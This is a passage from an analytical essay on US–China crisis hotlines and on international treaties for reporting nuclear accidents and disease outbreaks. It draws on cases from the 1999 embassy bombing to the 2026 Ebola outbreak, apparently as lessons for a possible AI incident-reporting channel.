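- On May 14, Jiang spoke to Clinton by phone, at Clinton's request.

The Chinese chronology mentions no earlier attempt to call. Clinton wrote in his memoirs that he telephoned Jiang to apologise and that, when Jiang wouldn't take the call, he apologised in public instead. By the time they spoke, six days after the bombing, crowds had stoned the American embassy in Beijing and the Chinese government had announced its demands and reprisals.

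The call was friendlier than the delay suggests. As Clinton remembered it, Jiang accepted that the president would not knowingly attack a Chinese embassy, but thought that people in the Pentagon or the CIA might have tampered with the maps to wreck relations. The US government said the CIA had got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong, partly because its maps were out of date. Many Chinese did not believe that a country with such good satellites could make this mistake. A quicker call might have eased tensions in the first days, but it couldn't have settled whether anyone had intended the attack. An American envoy tried to settle that in June, when he took an investigation report to Beijing, but he didn't persuade many Chinese officials.

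The leaders kept using the line after Jiang's refusal, and it became a useful way to handle business that both sides had prepared for. In July 1999, when Taiwan's president described its ties with the mainland as a relationship between states, Clinton called Jiang to reaffirm American policy. The call was meant to show that there was "no hidden American hand" behind the statement, according to an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Taiwan Gambit a Seeming Boon to U.S.-China Ties*. The two leaders also spoke twice that autumn, at Clinton's request, about China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Jiang apparently first placed a call himself in the spring of 2000, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. Chinese analysts privately took that call as a sign that he wanted steadier relations.

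The next emergency came on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea and the two aircraft collided. Kraska and Pedrozo's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* places the interception more than 75 miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3, with 24 people aboard, made an emergency landing without permission at a military airfield on Hainan.

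The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. He and his staff spent hours telephoning the Chinese foreign and defence ministries without reaching anyone who would discuss the collision. The fullest American accounts of April 1 concern these calls, so it is less clear how hard anyone tried the leaders' line. That evening an assistant foreign minister received Prueher and presented a settled position that the American plane had caused the collision and the United States bore full responsibility. American diplomats first saw the crew on the night of April 3. The next day Jiang demanded an apology and left for a tour of Latin America. On April 11 Prueher delivered a letter saying the US government was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. The crew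 flew out the next day.

In both crises, Chinese diplomats met the American ambassador in person within about half a day and delivered a prepared statement. Beijing avoided any unscripted conversation until it had settled its position, which was when Washington most wanted one. In 2001, Washington had 24 people and a plane full of secret equipment on a Chinese runway and didn't know what local officers intended to do with them.

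The two militaries already had the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which their defence ministers had signed in January 1998, but it provided no emergency number or duty staff. Officers discussed the collision under the agreement at a special session on Guam in September 2001, more than five months afterwards.

### The Defense Telephone Link and the rules for encounters

The United States proposed a line between the two defence establishments in 2003, according to Space War's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. Beijing balked for four years, until Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed on it in September 2007, according to an Associated Press report on China Digital Times. In the meantime, a Chinese submarine surfaced within five miles of the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* near Okinawa in October 2006, and China destroyed one of its own satellites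 in January 2007. Hudson Institute's *A military hotline would mean little*, an American commentary, cites both incidents but argues that the line would be of little use because it would not change how differently the two defence establishments respond to emergencies.

Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line* reports that David Sedney, a Pentagon official, and Major General Qian Lihua of the Chinese defence ministry signed the agreement in Shanghai on February 29, 2008. The two sides seemed to expect different things from the hotline. The Pentagon said it should be working within the month, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, while a Chinese spokesperson refused to name a date and spoke of political trust. Sedney said Washington would still have to work out with Beijing how to use the line, for which issues and when.

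Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call in April and congratulated General Liang Guanglie on his promotion to defence minister, according to Baker (2008), in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*. The first operational use was an offer of help after the Sichuan earthquake that May. Garamone (2008), in *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China*, quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calling the link "a very positive step forward". The earthquake call provides little evidence of what would happen after a collision.

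A 2015 annex on crisis notification, whose text the USC US-China Institute publishes, sets out the detailed procedure. A side that wants a call sends a written proposal with the names and titles of both speakers, the reason, a preferred time and an alternative. It should normally give 48 hours' notice, and the other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours, so the procedure is better suited to scheduled calls than to emergencies.

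In a crisis, however, either side may ask for a call without advance notice, so the 48 hours that Elmgren and Koh criticise is the rule for ordinary calls. But the annex sets no shorter deadline for replying in a crisis, and the mechanism is voluntary, so a government can follow the procedure and still refuse the call. If the requested official is unavailable, which is a common excuse, the other side may offer somebody else, and either side may delegate the call to a lower level. If the secure line fails, they should consider an ordinary one. Officials are also supposed to review every proposed call once a year, which would include those that never took place.

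The annex belongs to one of two memoranda that the defence ministries agreed in November 2014. That memorandum covers notice of major military activities, and the other sets rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet. According to a press summary by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, China had long opposed an agreement on encounters because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) opens by citing conventions on collisions at sea, civil aviation and unplanned naval encounters that both countries had already accepted. The National Interest's *MOUs* concludes that the memorandum created no new rules and that no American captain or pilot would have to change anything.

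The two sides signed rules for air encounters later, on September 18, 2015 (The Diplomat, *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Military Aircraft?*, 2015), and added them to the memorandum as its third annex. Under these rules, pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures" (The Himalayan Times, *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*). Glaser (2015) welcomed the result in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*. *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (China-US Focus, 2014) had been less enthusiastic about the original memorandum, calling it a step forward that did not address the basic disagreement and was unlikely to prevent some future incidents.

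The more sceptical view of these rules has held up better. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. Rules of behaviour help when both pilots want to avoid a collision, but they do much less when one government wants the other's aircrews to feel unwelcome. The Pentagon attributed the intercepts to that motive, while Beijing blamed the Americans for flying there.

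### General Milley's calls in 2020 and 2021

Calls between the two militaries have sometimes gone through. In late October 2020, days before the American presidential election, US intelligence agencies picked up signs that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Officers from the two militaries held their first working group on crisis communication by video on October 28 and 29. On October 30, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, head of the joint staff of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Milley later told senators he had assured Li that the United States was not going to attack.

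According to Milley's testimony, the Chinese side requested the next conversation on December 31, 2020, and the two generals spoke on January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Li evidently wanted to know whether the American government was stable, and Milley told him that it was.

Several conditions favoured these calls. The Chinese were the worried side, so they had a reason to listen. Nobody had died, neither government had accused the other in public, and Li didn't have to defend anything. He also had time to prepare for the second call, which took place eight days after the request. The reassurance was true and required no concession from Washington. It is harder to say how much it helped, because the Chinese government has not published an account of what Li believed or reported.

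Milley's calls to Li caused a political dispute in Washington. In *Peril*, a 2021 book, the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa wrote that Milley had promised to warn Li if an attack was coming. Donald Trump said this would be treason. Milley testified that he had been certain Trump had no plan to attack, that staff had listened to both calls, and that he had coordinated them with the defence secretary's office. Christopher Miller, the acting secretary in January 2021, denied authorising the second call. American officers are much freer than Chinese officers to call their counterparts, but this dispute gives the next chairman a reason to hesitate before calling.

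### Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon in 2023

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022. China claims the island as its territory and regards such visits as official support for Taiwanese independence. On August 4 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan and fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley tried to reach their Chinese counterparts that week, and *Politico* reported on August 5 that their calls had gone unreturned.

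That same day China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. Three cancelled military contacts: calls between theatre commanders, the annual policy talks between the defence ministries, and the maritime safety meetings. The rest suspended cooperation in areas including drugs and climate change. The Defense Telephone Link was not on the list and formally stayed in place, although nobody senior was answering it.

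The White House called the decision irresponsible and pointed out that some lower-level contacts remained. Beijing had cancelled talks on safety at sea even though missiles were landing in busy waters. It meant the timing as a signal. Pelosi had ignored its warnings, and it wanted to penalise Washington in a way the Pentagon would notice. Xi and President Joe Biden met in Bali that November, and Austin met China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia a week later, but the three cancelled contacts did not resume.

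The next refusal followed within months. On January 28, 2023, a Chinese high-altitude balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. The sequence then ran as follows:

- On February 1, American officials complained to the Chinese embassy in Washington.
- On February 2, the Pentagon told the public that it was tracking a surveillance balloon over Montana.
- On February 3, Beijing expressed regret and said that winds had blown a civilian weather airship off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to China.
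- On February 4, an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Austin immediately asked for a secure call with Wei, and Beijing declined.
- On February 9, China's defence ministry said that it had refused because the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries.

American officials rejected China's story that the balloon was for weather research, but some came to think that the wind really had blown it north while it was on its way to spy on Guam and Hawaii. If so, this was the kind of accident that early notice could have defused. China had days in which to say that it had lost control of a balloon, where it was heading and what it carried. But it couldn't have given an honest notice without admitting to espionage, and a dishonest one would have been exposed once the Americans examined the wreckage. By the time Austin called, little he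 could have learned from Wei would have changed anything. To be useful, the call would have had to come from Beijing a week earlier.

Contacts stayed poor through the summer. China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, had been under American sanctions since 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing cited the sanctions when it refused a formal meeting between him and Austin in Singapore that June. The Pentagon said then that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior defence leaders since 2021.

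### Why Beijing often does not answer

Chinese officials have openly objected to these channels, and their objections are more coherent than American complaints about unanswered calls suggest. The oldest objection concerns the American ships and aircraft that operate near China. The United States flies surveillance missions along China's coast and says that international law allows them, while Beijing says that they threaten its security. A hotline and a set of safety rules lower the risk of each mission, which Chinese officials argue makes it easier for Washington to continue the missions. American officials who have heard this argument often liken it to complaining about giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

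Asked about dangerous encounters in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu said the way to prevent them was for other countries to keep their warships and aircraft away from China's waters and airspace, and he advised those countries to mind their own business.

The argument that hotlines encourage risk-taking has some merit, since people do take more risks when they feel safer. But in 2022 and 2023 Beijing cut off talks and left calls unanswered, which was a fair trial of the opposite policy, and American patrols continued. American officials reply that they flew these missions long before there was a hotline and will fly them without one, so refusing to talk removes a safeguard without reducing the flights. They add that the person who died in the 2001 collision was a Chinese pilot.

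Beijing also suspends talks to press Washington for concessions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) notes that the PLA had tried to use suspensions, most recently in October 2008, to demand an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, legal limits on military contacts and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese power. Chinese officers say Washington must remove certain obstacles before military relations can be healthy, and they usually include surveillance near China's coast among them. They see no sense in continuing friendly exchanges while the United States arms what they regard as a Chinese province. In July 2024, after the two countries had restored most military contacts, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over new arms sales to Taiwan.

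Suspending talks has gained Beijing little. Washington has kept selling arms to Taiwan, and the talks have usually resumed without the concession that Beijing asked for. Some Americans quoted by the Congressional Research Service blame their own side for the suspensions, because officials who visibly prize the contacts give the PLA something to withhold. In Singapore in 2023, Austin said that dialogue "is not a reward". He wanted safety calls kept out of the bargaining, as they largely were between the American and Soviet navies. But Beijing has no reason to exempt the contacts that Washington values most unless it comes to value them as much.

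Third, Chinese officials tend to argue that trust, or at least respect for China's main interests, must come before a hotline, whereas American officials want one because the two sides distrust each other. In the Chinese view, a hotline can't do much between governments that disagree about the basis of their relationship. That is why the defence ministry talked about "atmosphere" after the balloon, and why Chinese officials dislike comparisons with the Cold War.

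The Moscow hotline is good evidence against the Chinese view that hotlines depend on trust, since Johnson and Kosygin used it without trusting each other much. But if Simon and Simon are right that it worked mainly as a signal of cooperation, the Chinese view has some support, because Beijing can clearly signal that it doesn't want to cooperate by not answering. Some Chinese strategists also see a benefit in uncertainty, because an American commander who can't be sure of getting a quick explanation may keep a greater distance. However, the same uncertainty may also lead the commander to assume the worst.

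An official in Beijing who wants to pick up the phone might not be allowed to. The PLA is the armed force of the Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, which the party leader chairs. The defence minister, whom American secretaries usually try to call, mainly handles diplomacy and does not command troops. In a serious incident, the top leaders first gather reports, often from the units involved, and then decide China's position. An officer who speaks to an American general before then risks contradicting the position they later take, and a mistake could end his career. He needs permission even to say that he doesn't know yet and will call back, which an American general can say without asking.

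The Chinese leadership's need for time to decide what to say explains the pattern of answered and unanswered calls better than the political arguments alone. Jiang talked easily about India in 1998 and about trade in 1999, and Li Zuocheng talked to Milley, because the leadership had that time in each case. Calls were harder when the Americans wanted an answer within minutes or hours. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Putting a duty officer in the room would only partly solve the problem. The officer could confirm that a message had arrived and pass it on quickly, but couldn't explain anything until someone far more senior had decided what to say.

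American officials have responded by asking for more contact at lower levels, especially between theatre commanders, who know what their own forces are doing. They also want calls to become routine, so that a request in a crisis doesn't look like a political event. Both ideas are sensible but depend on officials staying in their jobs. Li Shangfu lost his post in October 2023, seven months after taking it. General Charles Q. Brown, who succeeded Milley, reopened contact with General Liu Zhenli, the new head of the PLA's joint staff, that December. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025, and Beijing put Liu under investigation in January 2026.

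### The cyber hotline

The cyber hotline most resembles an AI incident channel, but it has left the least record of any US–China hotline. In May 2014 the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to set up a hotline for problems in handling those requests.

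The hotline's users were mainly police and security officials. The Justice and Homeland Security departments ran the dialogue for the United States, and the Ministry of Public Security led it for China. A typical request would be to investigate a server in the other country or to preserve evidence on it. If the reply was slow or useless, a senior official could raise the case by phone. In June 2016 the two sides agreed on the hotline's scope and procedures and planned to test it before September. They met in October 2017, under the first Trump administration, and again promised to make good use of it for urgent cases. That was their last publicly reported meeting at this level.

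Commercial hacking from China seemed to fall for a while. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions had dropped, although it dated the start of the decline to 2014, before the agreement. In late 2018 a senior American official said China had broken its promise, and the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies. In 2021 Washington and its allies blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft email servers around the world. Neither government has publicly described using the hotline in any of these cases.

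The 2015 agreement did not cover the intrusions that later worried Washington most. From 2023, American agencies warned that a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport operators, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a war. Another group, Salt Typhoon, spied on American telephone companies. Neither was stealing trade secrets for a Chinese business, and a police official in Beijing was unlikely to help the FBI investigate China's own intelligence services. Beijing denies the accusations. Its cyber agencies have called Volt Typhoon an American invention and accused the US National Security Agency of attacking Chinese networks.

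The two governments discussed Volt Typhoon in person. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials made indirect remarks that the Americans took as an admission and as a warning about Taiwan. The subject could therefore be raised, but a line for cooperation against criminals was the wrong place to do it once each side believed the other government was responsible. An AI incident channel could easily prove unsuitable for the same reason if most of the incidents that matter look like attacks.

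### Military contacts after Woodside

At their summit in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and promised government talks on AI. Beijing resumed everything it had cancelled over Pelosi's visit, though the first call between theatre commanders took almost ten months to arrange.

| Date | Contact |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Brown and Liu Zhenli speak by video |
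| January 2024 | Defence ministries hold policy talks in Washington |
| April 2024 | Maritime safety talks resume in Hawaii; Austin and Defence Minister Dong Jun speak by video |
| May 2024 | Austin and Dong meet in Singapore |
| September 2024 | The US Pacific commander speaks to the head of China's Southern Theatre Command |
| November 2024 | Dong declines to meet Austin in Laos |
| April 2025 | Maritime safety working group meets in Shanghai |
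| September 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Dong speak by video |
| Autumn 2025 | Hegseth and Dong meet in Malaysia; maritime safety talks follow in Hawaii |
| By early September 2026 | The US Pacific commander and the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command meet in Canada |
| November 2026 | Crisis communication working group meets in Washington; maritime safety talks follow in Shanghai |

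*Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the April 2024 call as one of many that American officials were holding to improve relations with China. In September 2024, China gave the United States some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there in more than 40 years. Washington had been asking for an agreement on launch notices since at least 2014 but still had none, so China's notice was voluntary, like Russia's notice about the Oreshnik missile two months later.

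Dong's refusal to meet in Laos, which the Americans attributed to arms sales to Taiwan, showed that Beijing was still willing to withhold military contact as leverage. It did so less often, though, and the maritime talks continued, even through the change of government in Washington and a trade war in 2025. After meeting Dong that autumn, Hegseth wrote that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems.

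The 2026 meeting in Canada may matter most in a crisis. According to *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么 建立机制降低风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 中华网, it was the first bilateral meeting between the American commander in the Pacific and the commander of the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan. The commentary presents the meeting as a way to build contacts where friction is most likely. Other ties were weaker, and in June Magnier's *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties* (2026) reported that analysts worried about shrinking institutional channels and a relationship that relied too heavily on the two leaders' rapport.

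The two militaries are to conclude "as soon as possible" the crisis communication memorandum promised at the September 2026 summit, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The promise appeared in a closing sentence, outside the eight numbered outcomes, together with the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. Both governments said they would speed up the work, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

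The crisis communication working group held its fourth meeting on November 2 and 3, six years after its first. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which carries the American account, names the heads of the delegations as Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's office for international cooperation. The delegations discussed additional channels and ways to communicate faster. Carras and Wang are the right people to write a procedure, but neither would make the decisions in a crisis. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry spoke warmly of the meeting and said the meeting's aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

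The maritime safety talks in Shanghai followed from November 18 to 20. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers reviewed the past year's record under the 2014 rules of behaviour. A Chinese military expert told the party-owned newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026) that good communication and emergency mechanisms could keep unexpected incidents from escalating, much as American officials had been saying for 20 years.

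The memorandum was still unfinished in mid-November. This time Washington seems to have been at least partly responsible for the delay. The *South China Morning Post*'s sources blamed disagreements inside the US administration, according to a Russian summary of its report, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026). Neither government has published a draft, so it is not known whether the new text would require anyone to answer a call, which the 2015 annex left voluntary.

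## Accident-reporting treaties for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the 2005 International Health Regulations require governments to report certain accidents and outbreaks of their own, and the information goes to other countries, including rivals. The US–China hotlines require less, since either side is free to ignore a call.

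### Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow told the world almost 68 hours later:

- On April 26, the plant's director sent his superiors a report with reassuring radiation readings, some of them from instruments that could register no higher. A government commission arrived that evening and saw how bad the damage was.
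- On the afternoon of April 27, buses took more than 40,000 people out of Pripyat, the town beside the plant. Soviet news media reported nothing.
- On the morning of April 28, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first looked for a leak of their own.
- By that afternoon, other Swedish stations had found the same contamination. The mix of isotopes pointed to a reactor and the wind pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, where officials said they knew of no accident.
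- At 9 p.m. Moscow time, a television newsreader announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about it on television until May 14.

The Soviet government had hidden a large nuclear accident before Chernobyl. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium complex in the Urals, and the government admitted it only in 1989. Most of the fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, and the CIA, which heard about the explosion within a few years, also kept quiet. In 1986 the wind carried fallout from Chernobyl to Sweden, whose government had strong reasons to make it public.

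The Soviet government also needed help. Within days of the explosion, its diplomats were asking Swedish and West German specialists how to put out a graphite fire. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a much franker account than the experts had expected, although it put most of the blame on the operators and too little on the reactor's design.

### The 1986 convention

In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, issued voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. Diplomats turned them into a treaty within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to report an accident that has released radioactive material, or probably will, if the release has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be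 large enough that it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no radiation level for this, so the government that had the accident decides whether the release is significant enough to report.

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government's first notice is due "forthwith" and needs to say only what happened, when and exactly where. More details should follow promptly, including the cause ("assumed or established"), the composition and height of the radioactive release, the weather, monitoring results and any steps to protect people nearby. The government has to send only what it knows at the time, and must update it as the emergency develops. Reporting in stages would also suit AI failures, which can take weeks to explain.

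The government can notify the affected states directly or through the IAEA, which passes the notice on. Every member and the agency itself must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

The convention applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", a phrase broad enough to include reactors on submarines and military bases. Its list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Under a separate article, states "may" report other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, declared that they would voluntarily report those involving nuclear weapons.

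An early test came on October 3, 1986, a week after the convention was adopted and before it took effect. An explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles northeast of Bermuda. By the next day Gorbachev had informed President Ronald Reagan and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The new treaty may not explain this disclosure, since the US Navy was bound to notice a burning submarine and the two leaders were due to meet in Reykjavik a week later.

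The convention has worked less well when nobody could prove where a release came from. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, but no government reported an accident. Olivier Masson and dozens of colleagues later traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to hurt anyone, so Russia could have argued that it didn't have to notify them even if the leak was Russian.

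A government can also interfere with monitoring instruments. After a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data to the international network that monitors for nuclear tests. Russian officials said that sharing the data was voluntary.

A state that thinks another has broken the convention can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out of both. Uzbekistan filed a declaration on these procedures in 2025, the year it joined, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (*Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

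### The International Health Regulations

For decades, international health rules listed the diseases that governments had to report. By the 1980s the list had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. No list could have included a disease nobody had seen before, so the regulations governments adopted in 2005 rely mainly on a test of whether an event must be reported.

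Four diseases still require a notice in every case. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a flowchart annexed to the regulations, names them as smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
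- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Governments must notify WHO if they answer yes to any two of the four questions. The fourth is whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions, which is an odd criterion because it makes the consequence governments most fear from reporting a reason to report.

The 24-hour limit for reporting an outbreak starts once officials have finished assessing the event, according to the Norwegian government's *IHR Brief 2*, and the notice should include laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths. National officials have up to 48 hours for the assessment, so a government can take three days without missing a deadline, not counting the time a local clinic needs to realise that something is wrong. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal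 Point communications protocol*, the health ministry must approve a notice before it goes out, even for a confirmed case of a disease that always requires one.

An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows how the test works. On May 5, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the northeast. Laboratory analysis on May 15 identified it as Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease. The facts below come from WHO (2026), but the answers are illustrative, not the Congolese government's own assessment.

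| Question | On May 5 | On May 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious effect? | Yes: high mortality, with four health workers dead within four days | Yes: 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: nobody knew the cause | Yes: a rare virus with no licensed vaccine |
| Risk of spread abroad? | Probably: miners and traders travel widely, and Uganda is close | Yes: Uganda had confirmed an imported case |
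| Risk of travel or trade limits? | Unclear until somebody suspected Ebola | Yes: other governments had restricted travel over Ebola before |

Two of the test's questions could already be answered yes on May 5, ten days before anyone knew which virus it was. The test's best feature is that officials can apply it without knowing the cause of an outbreak. The test could not help before the alert, and the first known patient had fallen ill on April 24. The standard Ebola test later missed the virus in 20 samples.

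The formal notice seems to have mattered little. WHO's bulletin gives no date for one from either government, and it lists following up on "the official IHR notification" among WHO's tasks. By then WHO had already declared an international emergency. The main delay was in detecting the outbreak, and in October WHO (2026) set a goal for every country to be able to detect new health threats within 24 hours by 2030.

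### What the reviews found about COVID-19

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states, finds that Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia on December 30, 2019. The news leaked within a day. WHO learned of the outbreak on December 31 from an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, a machine-translated Chinese news report on a disease-monitoring website, and a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission that WHO's staff in China noticed, none of which was a notice from the Chinese government to WHO.

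WHO asked for more information on January 1 and formally requested verification on January 3. Chinese officials briefed WHO staff on 44 cases that day, and WHO alerted all governments on January 5. China says it began reporting regularly to WHO on January 3.

Details about the virus came more slowly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by January 2, but no complete genome was public until a Shanghai-based team released one on January 11. Chinese experts confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading from person to person. The panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), says that information about cases arrived too slowly and that some of the duties to share it are too vague.

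The panel declined to assign blame. It concluded that the alert system was too slow for an airborne virus and that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". This is fair but incomplete, and rather lenient towards Beijing, because a vague rule doesn't explain why a laboratory would hold back a genome for nine days. The Independent Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021) summarises a study by Sudhvir Singh and colleagues, which compared the same chronology with the duties in the regulations and also found that they were not precise enough.

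Other governments wasted much of the warning they did get. WHO knew of 98 cases outside China when it declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, but most countries waited to see what would happen. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", and faster notices would not have fixed that delay.

China and WHO still disagree about what China has shared. In June 2025 WHO said that China had not provided the hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and information about the city's laboratories that it had requested. China's health commission replied that it had shared its data, and accused the WHO advisers of "subjective speculation", CGTN (2025) reported.

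### The amended rules and the United States

Governments approved amendments to the regulations on June 1, 2024, according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S* (2024). The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025 and for a remaining few on September 19, 2026, the date given in WHO's notice to governments (2024). They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". But under the new wording of the duty to notify, which the Council of the European Union reproduces, the 24-hour deadline still runs from the assessment, so a government can delay notification by assessing slowly.

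The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on July 18, 2025, one day before the deadline. The US health department's press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), incorrectly says that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns. WHO's recommendations under the regulations are not binding. The release also says that the amendments would have bound the United States whether or not it left WHO, which suggests that the older text still binds it.

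The United States left WHO in January 2026 but probably still has a duty to report its outbreaks to the organisation. The withdrawal could also reduce American access to information about outbreaks, as HealthDay's *Ebola outbreaks in Africa trigger global health emergency, US travel warnings* (2026) noted when the Ebola emergency began that May.

### Why governments report, and why they don't

Outside detection has done more than any legal duty to make governments disclose accidents and outbreaks. After the alarm at Forsmark, and after the news from Wuhan reached WHO, officials were responding to information that foreigners already had. A committee that reviewed the health regulations wanted to use this pressure deliberately. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reports that the committee wanted WHO to circulate unverified reports of a serious event if the reports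 were already public and the government concerned had not answered WHO's questions. Detection works best when the finder can name the source and is willing to speak. Europe's laboratories were willing to speak in 2017 but could not name the source, and the CIA chose not to disclose the 1957 explosion.

A government that reports an outbreak can expect other countries to close their borders to its people. The International Health Regulations try to protect it by requiring that travel and trade measures be no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. A country that exceeds this limit must explain why to WHO within 48 hours, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026). In practice, frightened governments still close their borders. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on November 24, 2021, and Britain announced a flight ban the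 next day.

Congo and Uganda had the same experience in 2026. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), its head thanked both countries for their "frankness" and told all others not to restrict travel or trade. A US entry ban took effect the next day, May 18. Cullinan's *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (2026) reported that 15 countries had imposed restrictions by May 28, some of which covered South Sudan, which had no cases. Health officials widely praised Uganda's response, and Uganda called the restrictions "unfair", according to The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). Congo's government was negotiating with Washington for an early end to the US ban, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

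The rewards for reporting are less certain. Cullinan writes that donors had pledged almost $500 million for the Ebola response by May 25, but that the total had fallen to about $290 million three days later. Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies?* points out that a government faces no penalty under the regulations for staying silent. In a statement published by WHO (2020), the chair of the review committee mentioned "the reluctance of some countries for early reporting" and said that these countries might need incentives.

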